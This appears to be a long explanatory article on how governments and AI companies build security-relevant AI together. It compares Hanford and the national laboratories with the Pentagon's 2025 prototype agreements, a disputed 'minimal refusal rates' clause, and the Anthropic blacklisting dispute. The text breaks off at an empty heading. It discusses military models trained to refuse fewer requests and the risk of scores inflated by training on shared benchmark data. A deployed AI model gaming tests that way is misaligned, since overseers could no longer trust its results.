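# How governments and companies jointly build security-relevant AI, and who answers for it

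## What it means for governments and companies to build a technology together

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them, mostly with investors' money and mostly for commercial customers. But a model that writes software for a bank can also search a foreign network for weaknesses, and one that summarises contracts can summarise intercepted messages. Governments have therefore got involved. The United States government buys access to frontier models, tests some of them before release, pays for military versions and takes shares in companies in the supply chain. The Chinese government has a declared policy of joining civilian and military technology development.

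"Frontier" describes how a model ranks against other models. A model loses that status when better ones are released, even though it hasn't changed, so any rule about frontier models needs a threshold or a list that somebody keeps current.

A hybrid structure is an arrangement in which a government and a company share the funding, control, staff, facilities or ownership of a technology's development. Writers on public administration often define the category more narrowly. Koppell (2003), for instance, studied "hybrid organizations", meaning governmental entities that mix public and private characteristics, which would exclude a private AI company with a defence contract. The wider definition is more useful for AI because many of the arrangements create no new organisation. Under either definition, people worry about accountability. The Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government*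 (2011), a survey for the US Congress of bodies ranging from park charities to venture capital funds, describes critics who regard the public and private sectors as legally distinct and fear that mixing them erodes political accountability.

Integration is the degree to which public and private bodies depend on each other's decisions, people, money and systems to produce a capability. It can grow without any new structure. An agency that buys a few hundred chatbot subscriptions has barely integrated with the supplier. If nobody at the agency remembers how to do the work without the chatbot three years later, the agency has become much more integrated, perhaps under the same contract. *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, by the policy researcher Elif Davutoğlu, makes a similar point about the United States. Defence units try out frontier models, agencies ask for early access,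 and security officials consult company executives. Davutoğlu argues that these small steps together turn commercial products into "elements of state capability" without nationalisation. Her commentary does not measure how far the process has gone.

### Six forms, in order of state control

The table runs from the form that gives a government most control over the work to the one that gives it least.

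| Form | Who owns | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who holds the knowledge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government arsenal | Government | Government | Officers and civil servants | Government staff |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | Government owns site and equipment | Government, which reimburses costs and usually adds a fee | Government sets objectives; contractor runs daily work | The contractor's workforce, with government access to information about the work |
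| Development contract | Usually the company; the contract settles rights in the result | Government, wholly or partly | Government states what it needs; company designs it | Mostly the company |
| Government shareholding | The shareholders, the state among them | All investors | Company management, subject to whatever rights the shares carry | The company |
| Voluntary testing agreement | The company | The company for development; government for its own testers | The company; government testers choose or negotiate the tests | The company; testers keep their findings |
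| Ordinary purchase | The company; the buyer gets a product, licence or access | The buyer, at a price | The company | The company |

The order is approximate. A government that owns a tenth of a company and never uses its vote has less control over it than a government that buys most of its output. The forms can also be combined. An AI company can hold a development contract, such as the prototype contracts the Pentagon signed with four AI companies in July 2025, while selling subscriptions to civilian agencies and letting government testers examine its next model.

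In an arsenal, the government owns the facilities and employs the people who know how to make the technology work. In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government still owns every building and machine, but the people who can run them work for the contractor. A testing agreement gives the government even less of this knowledge, since its testers can learn a great deal about how a model behaves without learning how to build one.

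### DuPont at Hanford

The second form spread in the United States because the arsenals were too small. In 1940 they could supply only about 5 percent of the munitions a global war seemed likely to need, so Congress paid for plants that the government would own and private manufacturers would run. Such ammunition plants numbered 77 at the wartime peak. The Manhattan Project, the programme that built the first atomic bombs, used the same arrangement for nuclear production, including at the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State.

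General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, wanted the chemical company DuPont for the job because it designed and built its own factories. DuPont was reluctant, since nuclear reactors were far outside its experience. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, a short official history, the company's engineers thought regular production in 1945 was possible under favourable assumptions but unlikely. Scientists had made only about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium by September 1943, and the plant was to make about a pound a day, according to the text of a memorandum between the government and the company on the B Reactor Museum Association's page *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*.

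DuPont also suggested that the government compare plutonium with the two rival routes to a bomb before committing to it, and then lent three of its staff to the five-member committee that made the comparison. So the government was relying on its future contractor's staff for advice before the contract existed.

The company accepted in December 1942, and the terms were unusual:

- The government paid all costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders refused to take a profit.
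- The government owned the plant, which cost about $350 million by the figure in TIME's *How to Make a Buck*, and it took all patent rights.
- The government carried the liability. The contract indemnified DuPont against losses, and President Roosevelt initialled a letter confirming that the United States assumed responsibility for the unusual hazards.

Isegoria's blog post *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* reproduces the passage of Groves's memoir that contains the letter. Groves adds that DuPont received its dollar soon after the war ended, but that government auditors disallowed the payment because the contract's full term had not run out. TIME reports that the government paid only years later, which does not quite match Groves's account. The indemnity was a much larger promise than the dollar. Estimates for cleaning up the Hanford site now run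 from $364 billion to $589 billion, though other operators ran the site for decades after DuPont left, so DuPont's work accounts for only part of that cost.

It is harder to say who directed the work. Formally, DuPont recommended the processes and equipment, the University of Chicago concurred and the government accepted. In practice, according to the Department of Energy, DuPont insisted on complete control from the start, and Groves liked the idea because he would not have to coordinate everyone else. The Chicago scientists had a subordinate role, but their concurrence still mattered because it gave the Army a technical opinion from people who did not work for DuPont.

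DuPont asked to leave Hanford as soon as the war was over. It left in 1946, despite a plea from the Secretary of War, and General Electric took over. Under DuPont's contract, the government kept the plant, the patents and any profits. But when it wanted new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina in 1950, it went back to DuPont, which still had the ability to organise a project of that size. The government had three antitrust suits pending against the company at the time. DuPont asked for full responsibility for design, construction and initial operation, and for a letter from President Truman confirming that the project mattered to national security.

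### The laboratories that followed

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime programme, and the commission kept the wartime model instead of turning the laboratories into civil service establishments. *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000) gives a main reason: most of the scientists refused to think of themselves as soldiers or civil servants, and universities and companies offered them more freedom and better pay. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) describes the resulting bodies as a special type of government-owned, contractor-operated research center. There were 23 of them in 1951 and 74 in 1969. After a decade of complaints from industry and Congress, the number had fallen to 39 by 1976.

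The Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) sets out the rules for the nuclear laboratories. The government chooses the subject areas and objectives, and the contractor uses its own scientific and managerial judgement to meet them. The contractor must generally set up a separate subsidiary that works only at that site and takes outside work only with permission. Its budget is usually a line in the department's budget, and the department's inspector general audits it. From the early years the commission claimed full access to information about the contractor's performance. A university or other non-profit operator may choose to take ownership of most inventions, but the department can keep ownership where the work concerns weapons or naval propulsion.

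That is about as much formal control as a government can have over people it does not employ, but it has not settled the question of accountability. Since the late 1980s the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has criticised the department for not holding these contractors to account. The department responded with a rule that made contractors liable for negligent acts, and later with a contract clause under which they lose some or all of their fee for specified failures. The contractors employ about 100,000 people and the department about 14,000, so part of the trouble may be that the department has too few officials to read all the information it is entitled to.

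Conflicts of interest caused a different kind of dispute. In 1954 the Air Force hired the engineering firm Ramo-Wooldridge to oversee the companies building its intercontinental missiles, on condition that the firm did not bid for missile hardware. Four years later the firm merged into TRW, which wanted to keep overseeing the work while also competing for defence production, and rivals objected. The congressional auditor argued that coordinating the missile programme was inherently a government function and that the Air Force should hire its own technical staff. A House committee rejected that view, and in 1960 a new private non-profit, the Aerospace Corporation, took over the oversight work. Dale and Moy point out that nuclear weapons contractors did not face such charges in this period because the law prohibited a commercial nuclear weapons industry, so there was no private market for them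 to favour.

### How frontier AI differs

The commercial market came first for frontier AI. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says the Pentagon once built critical technologies itself or tightly controlled their production, whereas private firms with global shareholders and their own internal policies now develop frontier AI. The contrast is fair for ownership and payment, but it overstates the difference in technical control, because DuPont demanded and got a great deal of it.

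The government got Hanford's patents, and later the right to inspect the laboratories' work, through contracts under which it paid the bills. A company that trains a model with private capital owes the government no such rights unless a law or a later agreement creates them. The government negotiates as a customer for a finished product, after the company has made the main design decisions.

AI models are also general-purpose. Plutonium had essentially one buyer, and DuPont could keep the work in a separate division. An AI company can set up a separate team for government work, but that team may use the same model that serves law firms and schoolchildren. A safeguard the company adds for the public can then hinder an intelligence analyst, and a change made for the military can affect users it wasn't meant for.

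An AI model is also easier to change after delivery than a reactor. Once built, a reactor stays more or less as the inspectors saw it, and at Hanford the radioactivity made a pile hard to alter even when its operators wanted to. An AI developer can retrain a model, adjust its filters or replace it with a successor. If the model runs on the company's computers, the change reaches the user without any act by the government. A test result describes only the version that was tested. An agency can ask for a copy that stays fixed, but it will then fall behind what everyone else is using.

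The state can still shape AI development. Davutoğlu points to export controls on advanced chips, which let the US government influence where companies build up AI capacity without owning them. The government also still has the old laboratories, which the Energy Department's Genesis Mission uses for AI research.

### Two meanings of "blurring"

People often say that AI blurs the line between state and company, and they can mean two quite different things by it.

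Companies hold capabilities that only states used to have. Writing in CEPA, Rostoum imagines a linguist at the National Security Agency who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. She would be so rare that the agency would have to save her for the most important targets. Software that handles every dialect removes that limit, and the company that makes it has the capability before any agency does and can decide who else may have it.

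The other is that states exercise power through systems that companies run. The government still decides whether to watch someone or strike a target, but that decision passes through a model whose behaviour a private firm has shaped and may still be changing. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its software for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons is an example, since the dispute was over who sets the limits on how a government uses the software.

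A state's power can depend on a company that has no dangerous capability of its own, and a company can have such a capability without any government relying on it. DuPont ran a plant on which the state's power depended, but it had no plutonium of its own to sell or withhold. A company with a dangerous new model and no government customers is an example of the second case. A government can test or regulate a company if the problem is what the company can do. But if the problem is what the government does with the company's system, more government control over the company may make it worse, so legislators, courts or independent auditors have to provide the check.

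### Four questions about accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Parliaments, courts and audit offices are all forums in this sense. The definition is deliberately narrow, so a company that publishes a long safety report has been open, but it is accountable only if somebody can question the report and act on the answer.

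To apply the definition to a contract or an agreement, one can ask who decides, who is told, who can check, and who can impose a consequence.

At Hanford, DuPont made most of the technical decisions and the Army accepted them. The Army knew what the company was doing, the Chicago scientists could check the physics, and auditors could check the company's one-dollar fee. It was harder to make DuPont face consequences, because the indemnity protected it financially and it wanted to leave the project anyway, so the threat of dismissal meant little. The roughly 1,500 people who lived on the land were less able than the Army to learn about the work, check it or impose consequences. They could go to court over the price of their farms, but when officials came to see those who remained as a security risk, an order in July 1943 gave them two days to leave.

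When an agency only buys access to a frontier model, the company decides how to train the model and when to change it. The contract determines what the agency is entitled to know. The agency can test the model's behaviour itself, but probably not the training behind it. Its main sanction is to stop buying, which becomes harder the further it has integrated the model into its work.

Those answers cover only the company. The same questions apply to what the agency does with the model: whether Congress learns of it, whether an inspector general can examine the records, and whether a court can order the agency to stop. Someone harmed by the system may need both sets of answers, and may find that contractor immunity protects the company because it did what the government asked.

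## The Pentagon's prototype contracts with four AI companies

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows" for everything from office administration to combat. In these workflows, a model carries out a task of several steps with little human prompting.

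Under these development contracts, the government was paying the companies to adapt existing models. The CDAO called its approach "commercial-first". Unlike at Hanford, the government did not pay for the underlying technology.

### How the agreements work

All four awards are other transaction agreements, which are often used for prototypes and are exempt from most US federal procurement rules. The name comes from the statutes, which let agencies enter into transactions "other than" contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes how successive administrations have tried to persuade developers of AI, robotics and quantum computing to bid for defence work. These agreements spare them much of the paperwork that deters commercial companies.

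Section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code, which governs the Pentagon's prototype agreements, defines a prototype loosely. A prototype can be a proof of concept, a pilot, a new defence use for a commercial technology, or a demonstration that something is useful in operations. It can be a finished product and does not have to be a physical object. A chatbot that millions of people already use can be a prototype if the military uses it in a new way.

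The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases, does not apply unless the parties choose to write parts of it into the agreement. In practice this means that:

- The company need not follow the government's cost accounting standards or certify its cost data.
- The parties bargain over patents and data instead of starting from the standard clauses.
- The company needs no plan for giving work to small subcontractors.
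- A losing bidder usually cannot challenge the choice of winner before the Government Accountability Office, which will consider only whether the agency was entitled to use this form at all.

Fraud law still applies, and the statute requires the Pentagon to hold a competition where practicable. Agreements that provide for more than $5 million in payments must generally include a clause giving the congressional auditor access to the company's records, though the statute exempts some companies that have not recently accepted government audits.

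A company normally qualifies for this treatment either by paying a third of the cost or by being a "nontraditional" defence contractor, meaning one that hasn't recently done defence work under the full cost accounting standards. Size doesn't matter, so Google's public-sector arm can qualify.

A prototype contract also lets the Pentagon give the company a production contract without a new competition, provided that the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the company completes the prototype successfully. Pentagon officials judge whether the prototype succeeded. A company that wins a small experimental award can therefore become the main supplier, and its rivals may get only one chance to compete, before anyone knows how large the eventual purchase will be.

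Entries in HigherGov, a commercial contract database, confirm that each award is a prototype other transaction agreement: *HQ08832590012* for OpenAI, *HQ08832590013* for Google, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase LLC. Anthropic also describes its award this way and says it lasts two years. xAI very probably signed through AIQ Phase, since the date, value and sequence of numbers all fit, but the entry does not mention xAI.

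| Company | Signatory | Start | Current end | Money committed, by the latest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | 16 June 2025 | 15 June 2027 | $1,999,999 (March 2026) |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 (August 2025) |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 (August 2025) |
| xAI (probably) | AIQ Phase LLC | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 (August 2025) |

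All four entries list the award as competed, so the awards already appear to meet the competition condition for a production contract. The entries also list "significant" participation by a nontraditional contractor and report no money from outside the government. The official notices describe separate agreements, although Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* described the companies as competing for task orders under a shared contract.

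The last column shows that the phrase "$200 million contract" is misleading. The Department of Defense initially committed just under $2 million to each company from its research budget, about 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling. By the end of March 2026, a month after OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks, the amount listed for OpenAI had grown by one dollar. The Pentagon may well be paying for classified work through channels that don't appear in a public database. But on the visible figures, these agreements bring the companies very little money, so the threat of losing one would be a weak sanction.

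The agreements are also "fixed amount", which means the government pays agreed sums for agreed work. Auditors therefore have much less reason to go through the companies' accounts than they did at Hanford, where the government reimbursed DuPont's costs.

### What the released pages contain

The official announcements left out nearly everything about what the companies would do. Much of what is publicly known comes from a freedom-of-information lawsuit that The Intercept, a news site, brought with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The suit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, containing the original agreements with all four companies and later amendments. The Intercept reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026. The site reads the documents critically and has been suing OpenAI over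 copyright since 2024, but its main findings rest on contract language that it quotes directly.

All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision that runs in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies:

- benchmark datasets, which are standard sets of test problems, drawn from military uses;
- briefings on operational missions and threats, to inform how the companies develop and release their technology;
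- its plans and strategies for adopting AI.

The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go, and give feedback on its strategy for adopting frontier AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through simulated real-world situations. Google was also to give the Pentagon classified and unclassified briefings on how foreign adversaries use AI, and to run seminars on deploying AI responsibly.

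The Pentagon presumably shares its benchmark datasets so that developers can improve their models on the tasks it will test. But a developer that trains on the test problems themselves will get a high score that is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar ones. Sharing the datasets is safe only if the Pentagon keeps other problems back for its own testing.

When the companies give feedback on strategy, they are advising a customer on how much of their own product to adopt, and how fast. DuPont's engineers were in a similar position when they helped the government choose between routes to the atomic bomb. When the Air Force hired Ramo-Wooldridge to oversee its missile programme, it at least barred the firm from bidding for missile hardware. The Intercept reports no comparable restriction on the AI companies, and it is hard to see how one would work, since their value as advisers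 comes from building the models.

Under the agreements, the companies also provide "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers their own future models may bring. The stated reason is that frontier developers can see what is coming and help the Pentagon avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that companies have a conflict of interest in reporting the risks of their own products. She argues that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have focused on risks that make the industry look good, such as an AI arms race. She would prefer that the public rely on independent assessment. The Pentagon has good reason to want the companies' forecasts, because nobody else knows much about a model before its release. Khlaaf's objection is strongest where officials have no other source to check the forecasts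 against.

The documents also bear on how far the engineers shape military uses. The contract language common to all four companies anticipates "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February 2026 goes further and provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including in combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a given region or field. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* presents the same engineers as a safeguard, and adds that safety researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop". (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Only Congress can change the legal name.)

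Both descriptions could be true. An engineer posted to a command can notice a misuse that nobody at headquarters would see. But the engineer's job is to make the system work for its users, and the engineer may not be allowed to tell colleagues without clearances what the system is doing.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that the contracts show engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The quoted passages support her claim of close cooperation and list intelligence analysis and autonomous systems as areas of work. But they don't show which applications any engineer built, because the government blacked out the descriptions of items added in later amendments.

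It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but that may mean little. A matching section would probably appear in the other companies' agreements for classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce.

### The clause on "minimal refusal rates"

Commercial models refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refused when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. Such refusals come partly from training and partly from filters around the model, and nobody has to read the conversation for them to work. A military user may find them merely obstructive, since an analyst assessing an enemy's explosives needs answers that a developer would not want to give the public.

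The released pages included an updated version of OpenAI's agreement, labelled P00003. The work it listed included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that are designed for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". The agreement did not specify which requests the models should stop refusing. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means few safeguards or none. It could also mean that the models should stop refusing legitimate military questions by mistake.

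Whether OpenAI agreed to this text is disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* traces how the government's account changed:

1. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents. The Pentagon released this one without marking it as a draft.
2. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version.
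3. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and asked for more time.
4. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that it might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.
5. Days later the lawyer told The Intercept that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, with no date.
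6. A Pentagon spokesperson stated that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI's account has been more consistent. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon proposed the language in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. But a separate page, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to a version of P00003. The signature page doesn't establish which version, and two drafts could easily have carried the same number.

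The Pentagon did ask for the clause, since OpenAI's own defence depends on that. The signed text would show whether OpenAI accepted it, but neither side had released that text when The Intercept published. OpenAI's agreement of 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted everything under it. Even if the phrase "minimal refusal rates" is gone from the final contract, the project to refine models for national security work seems to have survived, and the resulting model could still refuse much less than the public one.

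The episode also shows that this kind of check is weak. A news site had to sue to get the contract, and the government's lawyer then could not reliably say whether it was the right one.

### Onto the classified networks

The 2025 agreements covered prototypes. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked the companies to let it run their models on classified networks. Anthropic would not agree without contractual limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon excluded it. xAI and OpenAI reached agreements in February, and Google in April.

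On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that after the dispute with Anthropic the department wanted a wider range of suppliers.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, a Pentagon official said that some of the companies in the announcement had active contracts, while others had agreed terms but did not yet have formal contracts. The official did not say which companies were in each group. OpenAI told the newspaper that its entry on the list referred to an agreement it had made earlier in the year. Google's public-sector arm had described its own classified deal as an amendment to its existing contract, according to a Reuters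 story carried by Rappler. The other companies' progress is less clear, though a person familiar with Nvidia's deal described some of its wording.

OpenAI therefore moved from experiment to classified network through an amendment to an agreement signed in 2025, and Google apparently did the same. The Pentagon did not need to declare the prototypes a success, sign a production contract or hold another competition. "Prototype" is a legal category in such a contract, and it indicates little about how much real work depends on the system.

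The Pentagon plans to use the models at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Impact levels grade cloud computing systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. The Pentagon's published cloud-security guide stops at Level 6, but officials and suppliers commonly use "Level 7" for Top Secret and more restricted networks. A model cleared for Level 6 runs in an environment that officials consider safe for Secret data, but the clearance is not evidence that the model gives good advice.

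The companies agreed to "lawful operational use". AI developers normally have usage policies that restrict what their models may be used for, and many of these policies prohibit some legal uses. A lawful-use clause lets the government use the model for any legal purpose, even one the developer's policy prohibits. The limits then come from statutes, the Constitution and the Pentagon's own directives, and government lawyers initially decide what those permit.

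In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main restraint is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon can rewrite that directive. Warren adds that the department regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. Searching them with AI could be lawful and still look to most people like mass surveillance.

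The best argument for the clause is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. Khlaaf, who opposes loosening the safeguards, also dislikes seeing companies make decisions in warfare that belong to the state. But a lawful-use clause removes one restraint on the state and relies on the others being adequate, without strengthening the legislators and courts who are supposed to set them.

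The eight agreements may differ. Michael told CNBC that guardrails are negotiable and that the companies hold different views on them. The person familiar with Nvidia's deal said it requires uses to be consistent with civil liberties and constitutional rights, as well as applicable law. OpenAI says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, but The Intercept concludes from the wording that it allows anything the government deems legal.

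### Military versions of commercial models

In June 2025, Anthropic introduced its Claude Gov models, built for national security customers. Its prototype agreement went further by providing for models fine-tuned on Defense Department data. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples, which changes how it responds.

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a version of xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal portal for commercial AI, where Google's Gemini had been available since December 2025. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that these versions are cleared for Impact Level 5 and that ChatGPT Mil is meant for unclassified paperwork in areas such as planning, logistics and administration. The Pentagon described it as a familiar commercial product "tailored to warfighter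 needs", which may mean little more than a secure copy with some added features.

The Mission Models that The Intercept revealed in September may be quite different. "Mil" in a product's name indicates where it runs, but the disputed definition concerned how the model behaves. If OpenAI trains a military model to refuse fewer requests, safety results for the public version will no longer describe it, and evaluators would need access to the military version. The published material does not show who, if anyone, outside OpenAI and the Pentagon has tested one.

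### Who has asked for the terms

In September 2025 Warren questioned the Pentagon's award to xAI, after the company's chatbot had produced antisemitic posts, and asked whether Musk was benefiting improperly from his time in government. She wrote again in March 2026. In a letter of 6 July 2026 she complained that the department had revealed nothing about the substance of the May agreements beyond the phrase "lawful operational use", despite earlier requests from Congress.

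The letter contains ten questions. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. She asked why it chose Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model, and whether any official had discussed that award with Donald Trump Jr. Other questions were about using AI to choose targets and analyse bulk data on Americans. Her last question was what testing the Pentagon does to compare the accuracy of different companies' models for a given task. The answer to that one would probably reveal the most about whether the Pentagon can check what it buys.

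Warren asked Hegseth to answer by 20 July, in unclassified form as far as possible. It is unclear whether he replied. A senator cannot compel an answer without a committee majority willing to issue a subpoena.

Other reviewers have found the same shortage of information. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that even basic facts about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting, and how well they work, have had little public scrutiny. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that information was also lacking inside the government. It recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, and all four agreed.

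The companies may know little more once a model is in use. An American airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren, by The Intercept's figure, on the first day of the war with Iran. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part, he said he did not know.

Google employees had raised this problem in the week of the company's classified deal. Hundreds signed a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work, so that Google's technology would not be used in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways". They warned that because the work was classified, harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. In 2018, staff opposition had led Google to decide not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

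This time Google went ahead. It did not respond to the Los Angeles Times' request for comment, but Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that Google still opposed the use of AI for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The qualification is close to the wording of the Pentagon's own directive, so Google may have promised little beyond what the Pentagon already required of itself. Critics told Axios that such commitments rest on contract language that isn't legally binding. The employees cannot check that claim because Google has not shown them the contract.

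## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

After Anthropic refused the lawful-use clause and lost the Pentagon's business, the government declared the company a supply chain risk. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* describes this label as traditionally associated with foreign adversaries. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government was entitled to apply it.

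Anthropic had accepted military work within limits. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human oversight. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest judicial account of the dispute, that both prohibitions had applied from the start. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

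### From negotiation to blacklisting

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft wording by email. On 9 January Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that the "all lawful uses" clause be included in every department contract for AI services, which presumably left Michael little room to compromise.

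Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

A military operation in January added to the distrust. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, uses press reports in the court record to identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael says an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned Claude's use in the operation. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about law, morals or Claude's competence. Amodei later assured the Pentagon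 that Anthropic had no objection.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law under which the government can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. Events then moved quickly:

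- **27 February.** At 3:47 p.m. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.
- **3 March.** Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes.
- **4 March.** Anthropic received the notice. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
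- **5 March.** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products off all its systems within 180 days.
- **9 March.** Anthropic sued in two courts.

The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. That loss was small, since the prototype agreement had visibly brought in little money, but the designation threatened much more revenue. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and its overall 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

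### Two statutes and two courts

A supply chain risk designation is a US government finding that excludes a supplier from some or all government systems on security grounds. Hegseth relied on an older defence statute and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | Defence statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
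| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| What Anthropic lost | Contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | A place in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon |
| Where a supplier sues | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington |
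| Position in late November 2026 | Struck down, with a permanent injunction | Upheld by two votes to one; request for rehearing pending |

Neither designation was as broad as the announcements on 27 February. Lin found nothing in the defence statute that would let Hegseth exclude a company from other agencies or make every defence contractor stop dealing with it. The government's lawyers did not claim such broad powers either. According to the legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told her that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said that under this designation contractors could use an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, though the Pentagon might forbid that by other means.

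The cases under the two statutes went to different courts because Congress sends FASCSA challenges straight to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic (2026) filed its petition there under FASCSA's review provision. It challenged the defence-statute designation, and the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted online, in Lin's court in northern California.

### What the judges decided

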